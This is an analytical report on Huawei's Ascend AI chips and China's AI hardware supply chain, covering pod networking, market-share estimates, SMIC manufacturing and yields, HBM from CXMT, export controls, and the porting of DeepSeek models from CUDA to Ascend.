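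At this size Huawei can no longer build a non-blocking network. According to Epoch AI, the design connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 and eight groups in the full pod. Neighbouring chips exchange data quickly, but data crossing the pod passes through several shared switches and may have to queue. Huawei's headline figure of 2 terabytes per second for each chip counts both directions and measures only the chip's own connection to the network, so data may reach a distant chip more slowly. Developers can avoid some of the delay by keeping the heaviest traffic between nearby chips, but this is hard to program. Huawei hasn't published the measurements, such as the bandwidth between two halves of the pod, that would let outsiders judge how much speed is lost.

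It is also unclear how many full-size pods exist. The pod Huawei showed in Shanghai in July 2026 had 1,024 accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*. Together they provide about 2,050 PFLOPS at 4 bits, less than the 2,520 of a single 72-chip Rubin rack. In September Huawei said its 950 pods were in large-scale commercial use, but did not give their size. It also said the next pod, built from Ascend 960 chips, would join up to 4,096 of them, down from 15,488 in Xu's 2025 plan.

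Huawei has sold many of its smaller systems. By September 2025, it had delivered more than 300 of its 384-chip systems to just over 20 customers. A year later, the total for its linked systems was more than 1,000, with over 370 customers, according to The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. That averages fewer than three systems per customer, or about 1,000 chips each if every system were full. Huawei says clusters of about 100,000 chips are now normal for training some of the largest models, so most of its customers are probably running models or training smaller ones.

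Other Chinese companies are copying the approach. Almost every large computing vendor at the World AI Conference in July 2026 showed a linked system, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). The vendors included Lenovo and Sugon, whose Dawning 8000 is a cluster of 100,000 accelerator cards. The card count is a poor guide to useful speed without figures for the chips and the network between them.

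### Who sells the most accelerators in China

IDC counted 2.008 million accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to a report seen by Baptista and Pan of Reuters. Nvidia shipped 678,000 (34%), 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000 (28%), up from a little over 300,000. T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

IDC also divides the market into GPUs, which fell by 26% to 991,000, and other accelerators, which rose by nearly 80% to 1.016 million. These changes imply a total of about 1.9 million a year earlier, so the whole market grew by only about 5%. Chinese suppliers mostly replaced sales that Nvidia had lost. IDC's figures are not fully consistent. It credits Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon with 95% of the non-GPU chips, which would be about 965,000, but their shares of the whole market add up to only about 890,000.

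Unit counts are a poor measure of computing power, especially since IDC did not specify which Nvidia chips it had counted. The 678,000 Nvidia chips would equal about 100,000 H100s if they were all H20s, and 678,000 if they were all H200s. Huawei's 572,000 chips would equal between 290,000 H100s, if all were 950s, and 450,000, if all were 910Cs. Depending on the mix, Huawei could have supplied anywhere from less than half to four times as much computing power as Nvidia.

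Few of Nvidia's chips in China can have been licensed H200s. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) reports that licensed H200s brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to late July. At an illustrative price of $25,000 each, that is fewer than 36,000 chips. The rest of Nvidia's chips in China may have been H20s, other slow models or smuggled chips.

Published market shares differ widely:

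| Source | What it measures | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | chips shipped, first half of 2026 | 34% | 28% |
| Bernstein | AI chip market, forecast for 2026 | about 8% | about 50% |
| TrendForce | AI server market, forecast for 2026 | 21%, with all other foreign suppliers | part of the 56% for Chinese chip suppliers |
| Eric Xu | Huawei's own data, September 2026 | less than Huawei | no figure |

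The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of the market in 2025, the Los Angeles Times reported. Its 8% forecast for Nvidia can't be a share of the same units that IDC counts. Even if Nvidia had sold nothing in China after June, its 678,000 chips would be 8% of the year's market only if that market reached 8.5 million chips, which would require shipments in the second half to be more than three times those in the first. Bernstein may be measuring sales by value, or leaving out smuggled chips.

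TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, expects chips that Chinese internet companies design themselves to take a further 23% of the AI server market (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). That group probably includes chips like Alibaba's, which IDC instead lists beside Huawei's. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to sell about $21 billion of AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*.

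Xu's claim that Ascend has overtaken Nvidia is the hardest to check. He told reporters in September that he thought Ascend's share was larger, but conceded that Nvidia's was difficult to measure, and Huawei published no data. The claim could still be right, because Nvidia led by only 106,000 chips in IDC's count. If that many of Nvidia's chips were smuggled, Huawei was already ahead in legal sales, which are the sales it can observe. Huawei may also have passed Nvidia after June, when IDC's count ended. None of these figures includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which are mostly Nvidia's.

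### The roadmap to 2029

On September 17, 2026, Huawei updated its plans to bring the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters and the 960PR by one quarter, and to add a chip for 2029. The table uses specifications from Tom's Hardware, with TPP calculated from the 4-bit speed. Huawei calls the 980's figures preliminary.

| Chip | Due | Speed at 8 bits (PFLOPS) | Speed at 4 bits (PFLOPS) | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
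|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 16,000 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 32,000 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 56,000 | 288 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 112,000 | 384 | 38.4 |

If Huawei keeps to this schedule, its chips will match the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100 in 2027, five years after that chip came out, and that of the B300 in 2028. In 2029, the 980 would still be slower than the 2026 Rubin chip. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

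Much of the planned improvement is in 4-bit arithmetic, which is mainly useful for running models. The 970's 4-bit speed is 75% higher than Huawei planned in 2025, but its 8-bit speed, which matters more for training, is 10% lower. SMIC's next process will make circuits only about 20% denser, by Epoch AI's estimate, so Huawei has to get most of the gains from larger dies or more dies per package.

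### More demand than Huawei can meet

Xu said in September that Huawei could not make enough chips even for China and so had no plans for large-scale expansion abroad, though it supplies a few countries in limited volumes. However, Huawei's cloud business scheduled an Ascend 950 service for customers outside China from November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026), but renting out computing needs far fewer chips than selling hardware in every market.

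Rising prices support Xu's account of a shortage. Huxiu reports that quotes for the 950DT rose by 20% to 50% in two months and that the 950PR went from about 60,000 yuan early in the year to more than 80,000, and it attributes the increases mainly to the cost of memory. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) put the rise for the 950DT at 60%. Part of Huawei's revenue growth in accelerators therefore comes from charging more for each chip.

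DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. That is at least half of the roughly 320,000 that Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make in 2026. In 4-bit arithmetic, 160,000 of these chips would have about as much computing power as 24,000 B300s.

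## Making the chips in China: foundries, memory, equipment and design software

Huawei sells every Ascend chip it can get, so its sales depend on how many chips Chinese factories can produce. Its competitors have the same problem. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than design skill. Shortages of foundry capacity, high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking machines or design software could each limit Chinese production.

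### Why design is easier to replace than manufacturing

Designing a chip takes engineers, software and money, and engineers can change employers. Moore Threads, founded by the former head of Nvidia's China business, was mass-producing an AI chip five years after it started. CSIS counts at least nine Chinese companies that have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips.

A chip plant needs billions of dollars of machines, many of which only a few foreign companies sell. It also needs staff who have learned, by processing thousands of wafers, where defects come from. Fujian Jinhua had the building and the money in 2018 but stalled when its suppliers' engineers left. China therefore has more than a dozen companies that design AI chips but only one foundry that mass-produces them at the 7-nanometre level.

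Manufacturing explains only part of the gap with Nvidia. The B300 has about twice the processor silicon area of an Ascend 950 but does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast. Denser circuits and higher power account for some of the remaining difference, and better design probably does too.

### How SMIC prints fine circuits with older machines

A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and the plant then etches that pattern into the layer below. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. In one exposure, the best DUV machines can print lines no closer than about 80 nanometres apart, but the densest layers of a 7-nanometre chip need lines about 40 nanometres apart. The "7" is a label for the generation and doesn't measure anything on the chip.

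SMIC closes the gap by patterning the same layer repeatedly. In the simplest method, the plant prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again and prints the lines in between. The second pattern has to land within a few nanometres of the right place, or neighbouring lines touch and short-circuit. To reduce this risk, the plant can instead print a row of ridges, cover them with a thin film and remove the ridges, leaving a wall of film where each side of a ridge stood. Each ridge produces two lines, and repeating the process produces four. The walls form closed loops, so the plant needs further exposures to cut them into separate lines.

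TSMC showed that the approach works when it made its first 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines in 2018. But every extra pattern adds steps that take time and can introduce defects. A layer that needs four exposures occupies the lithography machine for about four times as long, so a plant with a fixed number of machines finishes fewer wafers. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished chip, compared with about three months on similar TSMC processes, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*. Slow production also means engineers wait longer to find out whether a change has helped.

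SMIC is still improving. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. That is half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with N+3 showed higher density than before but much lower efficiency than global competitors' chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get past the 5-nanometre level this decade.

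### Good chips per wafer

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. If defects fall at random, a large die is more likely to contain one:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

SMIC doesn't publish its yields. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for one of Huawei's phone processors, which has a die of 137 square millimetres. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, about 35% of the 400-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 950 would be usable. A standard wafer has room for about 143 of these dies, and each Ascend 950 needs two. The table compares yields of 35% and 70%, assuming that a processed wafer costs $10,000.

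| | 35% yield | 70% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Good dies per wafer | 50 | 100 |
| Ascend 950 chips per wafer | 25 | 50 |
| Cost of each good die | $200 | $100 |
| Cost of the two dies in one chip | $400 | $200 |

Low yield therefore adds about $200 to a chip that may sell for $20,000. The bigger problem is that each wafer supplies half as many chips. Actual losses may be smaller than in this example, since chipmakers can still use some flawed dies by switching off the faulty part.

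Huawei gets more than twice as much computing power from a wafer by making the slower 950 instead of the 910C, because the 950's dies are smaller. By the same calculation, the larger dies of the 910C would yield only about 18% at this defect rate. One wafer would then supply seven 910Cs with a combined TPP of about 88,000, or 25 of the 950s with a combined TPP of about 200,000.

### How much capacity SMIC has

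Estimates of Chinese capacity for advanced chips differ by more than a factor of two. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected SMIC to reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and called those figures conservative. Reuters reported in *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) that, according to Nikkei's sources, all Chinese plants together produced fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years.

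At the yields above, Huawei would need about 3,600 wafers a month for the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026. Phones probably take far more, about 13,000 wafers a month if Huawei sells 50 million a year, each with a 137-square-millimetre processor. The total of nearly 17,000 would be most of Nikkei's figure, leaving little for the other designers. By Patel and colleagues' figures, it would be less than a third of SMIC's capacity, and the other designers' main problem would be memory. The phone estimate is probably too high, because some of Huawei's phones have older or simpler processors.

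SMIC's accounts are consistent with a shortage but don't prove one. It used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. In the third quarter, its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion and its net profit more than doubled, according to Ma (2026), *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, in the state-run Global Times. But these figures cover every kind of chip SMIC makes, and its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that most of the second-quarter surge came from simpler parts, such as power-management chips.

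Huawei is also building its own plants. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

### Stacking circuits instead of shrinking them

Huawei hopes to get around the limit on transistor density by stacking one layer of circuits on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is first using the method in its 2026 phone processors, for which it reports 54% more transistors in the same area and 41% lower power use. Epoch AI doesn't expect an Ascend AI chip made this way until 2030.

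Huawei is starting with phones because small dies are easier to stack. A plant that bonds two whole wafers together can't sort out the bad dies first, so a stack works only if both its dies do. At a 70% yield, about half the stacks would be good (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). For 800-square-millimetre dies with a 12% yield, only about 1% would be. Phone chips also produce much less heat than accelerators, and heat is hard to remove from a stacked chip.

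### High-bandwidth memory

Until recently, the HBM in Chinese accelerators came from South Korea. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found Samsung and SK Hynix memory in Huawei's 910C. BIS announced its controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, but gave suppliers until December 31 to comply. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China before the deadline, according to Patel and colleagues, more than half of the 13 million that Chinese firms had stockpiled. Del Sozzo and colleagues interpret the rule as generally still allowing HBM2, an eight-year-old standard, but blocking the faster kinds that followed.

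Some restricted memory kept reaching China through the exemption for HBM packaged with a processor. Patel and colleagues allege that two Samsung distributors supplied non-functional chips with HBM attached, which are useful only for their memory. They believe this particular trade stopped in 2025 after they exposed it. They also report that during trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but didn't ask for access to TSMC or lithography machines, which suggests that Beijing also saw memory as the tightest limit then.

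The main Chinese alternative is CXMT, which is doing well in ordinary DRAM. It had 7% or 10% of world revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (press reports give both figures and attribute both to Counterpoint), up from about 4% a year earlier. It has had more difficulty with HBM. CXMT had reportedly begun to make HBM2 by August 2024, and two years later it was testing HBM3E, which SK Hynix and Samsung had been selling since 2024. Reuters reported in October 2026 (*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*) that CXMT would begin limited production of HBM3E within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and it performed more like the previous generation in tests.

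HBM yields can be low even when each step goes fairly well, because a single bad layer ruins a stack. If each layer in an eight-layer stack succeeds 95% of the time, about 66% of stacks work (0.95⁸). If each layer succeeds 85% of the time, only 27% do. The gap between CXMT's and SK Hynix's yields may therefore be smaller per layer than per finished stack, and modest per-layer improvements could more than double CXMT's output.

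CXMT is adding capacity as well. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects it to start 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028, according to Epoch AI. Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs* reports that the company raised 57.9 billion yuan in a share listing in July, and cites sources who put it three to five years behind the market leaders. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts the gap at only one generation. Both estimates can be right, since a company may be one generation behind in what it can make but much further behind in making it cheaply and in quantity.

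Even if Huawei designs the memory for its 950 series, another company has to manufacture it. Epoch AI thinks that CXMT probably does so for the 950PR. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production shows how much still depends on foreign memory:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
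| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and a smaller company, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM, and about a third use foreign HBM. The smuggling figures are speculative because Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in distributors' revenue.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and that CXMT's output would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The CXMT forecast looks about right. The forecast for total Ascend production was too low, mainly because half of Huawei's 2026 chips don't need HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading models. The 950PR can use it because the chip specialises in prefill.

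### Chipmaking machines

Chinese toolmakers had 10% to 15% of their home market before the export controls tightened, and their share had more than doubled by 2025. CSIS puts their share of etching and thin-film deposition equipment at 40%. It also reports that Naura supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28-nanometre production. Most of the gains are probably in older processes like this one.

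Chinese chipmakers can also still buy some foreign tools despite the export controls. Japan and the Netherlands have often taken six months or more to match new American controls, and Chinese plants have used the delay to order years' worth of machines, according to Patel and colleagues. As of September 2025, ASML could still ship one DUV model capable of 7-nanometre work to some SMIC plants. The controls also don't cover most of the machines that bond wafers for LogicFolding. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter.

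Lithography is the weakest point. Scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built an EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines, according to CSIS. This laboratory machine is still far from one that a factory could run day and night, and China would need to make its own mirrors and light sources to build EUV machines in quantity. Epoch AI expects no usable Chinese EUV machines until after 2030.

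YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory (the kind that stores files), made one of the largest efforts to drop American suppliers. More than 800 staff worked on it over two years, starting well before BIS put the company on the Entity List in December 2022. The work is slow because a Japanese machine can contain American valves or sensors, so staff have to trace the parts as well as the machines.

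YMTC has since grown 5.1-fold, apparently in quarterly revenue, between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Futurum. Nanya, a Taiwanese memory maker, grew 4.4-fold over the same period, so a recovering memory market probably explains most of YMTC's growth. The figures show that YMTC kept producing and selling after its listing, but not how much of its American equipment it has replaced. Machines it bought before December 2022 may still handle much of its production. Flash memory is also a favourable case, because makers add capacity mostly by stacking more layers, which depends less on lithography and more on the etching and deposition tools that Chinese companies are best at.

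### Design software

In late May 2025, BIS barred the three main suppliers of design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, from selling to China without a licence. Siemens EDA has a German owner but is a largely American business. The three had more than 70% of the Chinese market, according to Xinhua. BIS withdrew the requirement about five weeks later, in early July, as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its own restrictions on rare earths.

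The ban was too short to show what Chinese designers would do without American software. A complex chip takes a year or more to design, and customers could often keep using programs they had already installed. A longer ban would have done more damage, because designers need updates whenever a foundry changes its process. The software relies on files from the foundry that describe what its machines can print, and an old version may not handle a new process well.

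The largest Chinese supplier of chip design software is Empyrean, which BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024. Its tools are strongest for analogue chips and display panels, but cover only part of the work of designing a large digital processor. Huawei said in 2023 that it and its Chinese partners had developed tools for designing chips at 14 nanometres and above, two generations behind the process it uses for its best chips. For LogicFolding, the software must also spread a circuit across two layers and check the timing and heat of both together. Epoch AI lists design software among the areas where Huawei still needs significant advances to meet its 2031 target.

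Even so, design software limits Chinese output less than memory or chipmaking equipment does, because one copy, pirated or not, is enough for any number of chips.

### Chinese output compared with Nvidia's

Early in 2026, Del Sozzo and colleagues put the production capacity of Chinese companies like Huawei, measured by total computing power, at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2.2% in 2027. They took the figures from another source, and The Wire China traces the 5.3% to Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations. Under the same assumptions, Huawei would make 18% as many chips as Nvidia in 2025 and 40% as many in 2027.

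McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calculated a median and a high case, and 5.3% belongs to the high one. It assumes that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025 and would make 4 million Ascend 950s in 2027, while Nvidia's output would grow from 4.5 million chips to about 10.1 million. The percentages also imply how fast McGuire expected Nvidia's chips to be. In 2025, Huawei's 800,000 chips at a TPP of 12,500 come to 10 billion, so Nvidia's total was

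10 billion ÷ 0.053 ≈ 190 billion

or about 42,000 per chip, which fits a year of mostly Blackwell chips. The same calculation for 2027 gives about 144,000 per chip, close to Rubin's level. Huawei's total would grow 3.2-fold, because it would make five times as many chips but each would be a third slower. Nvidia's would grow 7.7-fold, from 2.25 times as many chips, each 3.4 times as fast.

McGuire thought the high case was very aggressive, but Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei did make about 800,000 chips in 2025, though some were slower 910Bs. The table compares the estimates.

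| Source | Year | Huawei's chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 2025 | 400,000 | under 3% |
| McGuire, high case | 2025 | 800,000 | 5.3% |
| McGuire, high case | 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | 3.8% |
| McGuire, high case | 2027 | 4 million | 2.2% |
| Epoch AI, with Chinese HBM only | 2028 | – | about 1% |

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100 equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. Across the range of its estimates, Huawei's output is at most 6% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI credits Huawei with about 80% of China's AI computing output, so adding the other Chinese designers would raise the central estimate to just under 5% of Nvidia's output.

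Estimates below 1% usually count fewer chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips, excluding the 910C, at less than 1% of the output of all Huawei's American competitors. Those chips would equal about 1.6% of Nvidia's output alone.

If Huawei used only Chinese HBM in 2026, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, giving it nearly 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's memory lead to shrink to 11 times as CXMT expands, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, for a total gap of about 100 times. More Chinese memory therefore helps Huawei a great deal, but less than it would if Nvidia's chips did not improve. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for running chatbots, Huawei's share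 would be 3.2% in 2028.

Bernstein has the most optimistic forecast, estimating that China's supply of AI chips could exceed domestic demand by 2028, according to Wccftech. That could happen even with output at 1% to 5% of Nvidia's, if Chinese demand were low enough. But by McGuire's count, American cloud companies were investing about seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, and McGuire expects Chinese demand to grow faster than supply. If Chinese companies wanted a seventh as much computing power as American ones, that output would fall well short. Bernstein's forecast would therefore require either much faster growth in Chinese memory production or weak demand.

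Huawei's output could grow faster with more HBM. Patel and colleagues calculated in 2025 that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the processor dies China could produce. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China has 18 times as much wafer capacity for HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents a year. That is up to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output but still less than Nvidia's 23 million in 2026.

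## Moving AI software from Nvidia to Chinese chips

Most AI programs rely on Nvidia's CUDA software, so developers have to adapt them to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. By December 2026 DeepSeek was serving one of its main models to many users on these chips, but nobody had yet shown a leading model trained from scratch on them.

### What CUDA does

Researchers usually write a model in Python, using a framework such as PyTorch. When the model runs, the framework turns it into a long series of operations, such as multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers). For each operation, the framework starts a kernel, a small program that runs on the accelerator. CUDA includes a language for writing kernels, a compiler that translates them into the chip's own instructions, and large libraries of finished kernels. Huawei's CANN has the same parts for its Ascend chips. A researcher who changes chips can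 often keep most of the Python, but someone has to replace the kernels.

Writing a kernel that works is fairly easy, but making it fast is hard. The Ascend 950DT can do about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, but it reads only about 4 trillion bytes a second from its memory. A simple kernel might fetch two 8-bit numbers, multiply them and add the result to a running total. It does two operations for every two bytes it reads, so it can do at most 4 trillion operations a second, or 0.4% of the chip's peak. A good kernel for multiplying two matrices loads blocks of both into a small, fast memory inside the processor and reuses each number hundreds of times before fetching more. The best block size depends on the chip, the shape of the matrices and the number format, which is why Nvidia's libraries contain so many versions of the same operation.

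*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), a SemiAnalysis study, shows how much kernels matter. It measured the performance of DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several companies' chips from the model's release in April 2026. On AMD's MI355X, the model at first gave each user only one or two tokens (words or parts of words) a second. AMD's engineers raised the chip's output more than 100-fold in about a month, almost entirely by replacing generic kernels with ones suited to the model. Even on Nvidia's B200, which had good software from the start, output per megawatt rose about 1.7-fold in six weeks.

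New models also tend to work on Nvidia's chips first. The two main open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, ran V4 on Nvidia's chips as soon as it came out. A developer using another chip may have to wait weeks for each new model to run well, or write the kernels itself. Huawei has tried to make switching easier by imitating CUDA more closely. Partly because of this, Chinese technology companies planned to use the Ascend 950PR more widely than earlier chips, according to Reuters sources quoted by Wccftech.

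### Porting a model to Ascend

Porting starts with the framework, which must launch the right Ascend kernel for each operation. When DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in September 2025, Huawei's engineers and outside developers quickly adapted the Ascend version of vLLM and published instructions for installing the extra kernels, Tom's Hardware reported.

The chip must also support the model's number format. DeepSeek released R1's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, in 8-bit floating point, which the Ascend 910B can't process. BestHub's *Deploying DeepSeek R1 on Huawei Ascend 910B*, a practitioner's guide, gets around this by converting the weights to 16 bits. The model then takes up about 1.4 terabytes and needs 32 chips in two machines. At 8 bits, it would take up about 670 gigabytes and fit in one machine, whose 16 chips hold 64 gigabytes each, or about 1,000 in total. The missing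 format can therefore double the hardware a customer has to buy.

Engineers then rewrite the kernels. V4's design would have required hundreds of small operations, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's technical report. DeepSeek replaced most of them with fused kernels, which do several operations at once and avoid writing each intermediate result to memory. Ascend chips have two kinds of core that run separate programs, one for multiplying matrices and one for simpler work on lists of numbers. Engineers can't translate a CUDA kernel line by line, because the Ascend version has to divide the work between the two kinds of core and keep both busy.

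DeepSeek avoids much of this by writing kernels in TileLang, an open-source language that hides many details of the chip. A chipmaker adapts TileLang's compiler once, and developers can then use much of the same code on its chips. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released TileLang support for the Ascend 950, along with Ascend versions of its libraries. DeepGEMM-Ascend multiplies matrices and keeps the commands of the Nvidia version, so programmers don't have to learn a new interface, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. DeepSeek says it reached 99.8% of the 950DT's theoretical speed in some 16-bit tests, according to Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026). Whole models run at a much lower share of peak speed because they also spend time on other operations, memory access and communication.

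DeepSeek also says every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend counterpart (杨, 2026, *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*). If so, missing kernels should no longer stop DeepSeek from training on Ascend.

The next problem is communication between chips, mainly the traffic to and from a model's experts. DeepSeek divided V4's experts into small groups, so that while the chips calculate for one group, they fetch the data for the next and send back the results of the previous one. This made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as a strong version without the overlap. DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia and Ascend chips, but in April it released only the CUDA code.

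Chips can hide the communication completely if their network is fast enough for their arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V4* contains a formula for this. Let *h* be the number of values that represent a token and *d* the width of an expert's inner layer. Each visit to an expert takes 6*hd* operations and moves 3*h* bytes, so the network keeps up as long as

operations per second ÷ bytes per second ≤ 6*hd* ÷ 3*h* = 2*d*

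For V4-Pro, 2*d* is 6,144. A 950DT does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and can send about 1 trillion bytes a second in each direction, a ratio of about 1,000. Its network is therefore about six times as fast as this calculation requires, at least between nearby chips. Huawei's fast links solve this problem, which is easier to solve for chips that calculate slowly, but they don't make the chips calculate any faster.

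Engineers also have to check that the model still gives the right answers, because a faulty kernel may not crash. In Nvidia's own TensorRT-LLM program, for example, one kernel worked only for models that represent each token with 4,096 values, while V4-Pro uses 7,168. A safety check rejected the model, and Nvidia's engineers removed the check. For more than a week the program ran V4-Pro without an error message and produced corrupted text, until Shan and colleagues found the fault.

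Ascend has had similar errors. Developers of its vLLM version fixed an accuracy problem that affected DeepSeek's V3 and R1 on long texts, according to vLLM Ascend's *Release note*. The strictest check is to compare a new kernel's output with a trusted kernel's bit by bit, as DeepSeek does with TileLang and CUDA kernels. This is difficult because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A looser check is to repeat a published test. AISBench's *Evaluating DeepSeek-R1’s Mathematical Capabilities Based on Ascend 800I-A2* describes reproducing R1's scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems. One set has only 30 questions, so each answer changes the score by more than three percentage points, and the test could miss small errors. These errors matter more in training, where each step builds on the one before.

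The last step is to recover speed. A single Ascend 950DT running DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash went from 2,469 tokens a second to about 6,800, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. DeepSeek got this gain from a newer version of CANN, better kernels and spreading the model's experts over 64 chips instead of 32.

Huawei also needs outsiders to do this work for other models. Eric Xu said in 2025 that Huawei customers had raised many issues with Ascend after DeepSeek went open source. That August, Huawei began publishing CANN's source code and set up a committee to steer its development, according to the company's *Ascend* (2025). In August 2026 it released the foundations of its compiler, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend*.

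### Running finished models

Inference was the easiest stage to move. It depends heavily on memory speed, where Huawei's chips are closest to Nvidia's, and a service can send requests to other machines when one fails. Huawei's chips began serving DeepSeek's models on a large scale around Chinese New Year 2025. In early tests by DeepSeek, Huawei's 910C had about 60% of the inference performance of Nvidia's H100.

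In June 2025, Huawei and the Chinese start-up SiliconFlow claimed that Huawei's 384-chip system ran R1 more efficiently than Nvidia's H800 and H100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*. They measured efficiency as tokens per second per unit of peak arithmetic speed. A slower chip can score higher on this measure, so the result is better evidence about Huawei's software than about how many chips a customer would need.

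V4 was the first DeepSeek model designed with Ascend in mind from the start. Huawei said on release day that all its linked Ascend systems could run the model, and Shan and colleagues found that DeepSeek was already using Huawei chips for part of its public service. Only CUDA had worked on the first day for V3 and R1. Shan and colleagues counted CANN and CUDA as the only software stacks ready for V4. Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads also adapted their chips to V4 on release day, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026). This is consistent with Shan and colleagues' count if "adapted" only means that the model ran, since AMD's chips also ran V4 that day, but too slowly to be useful.

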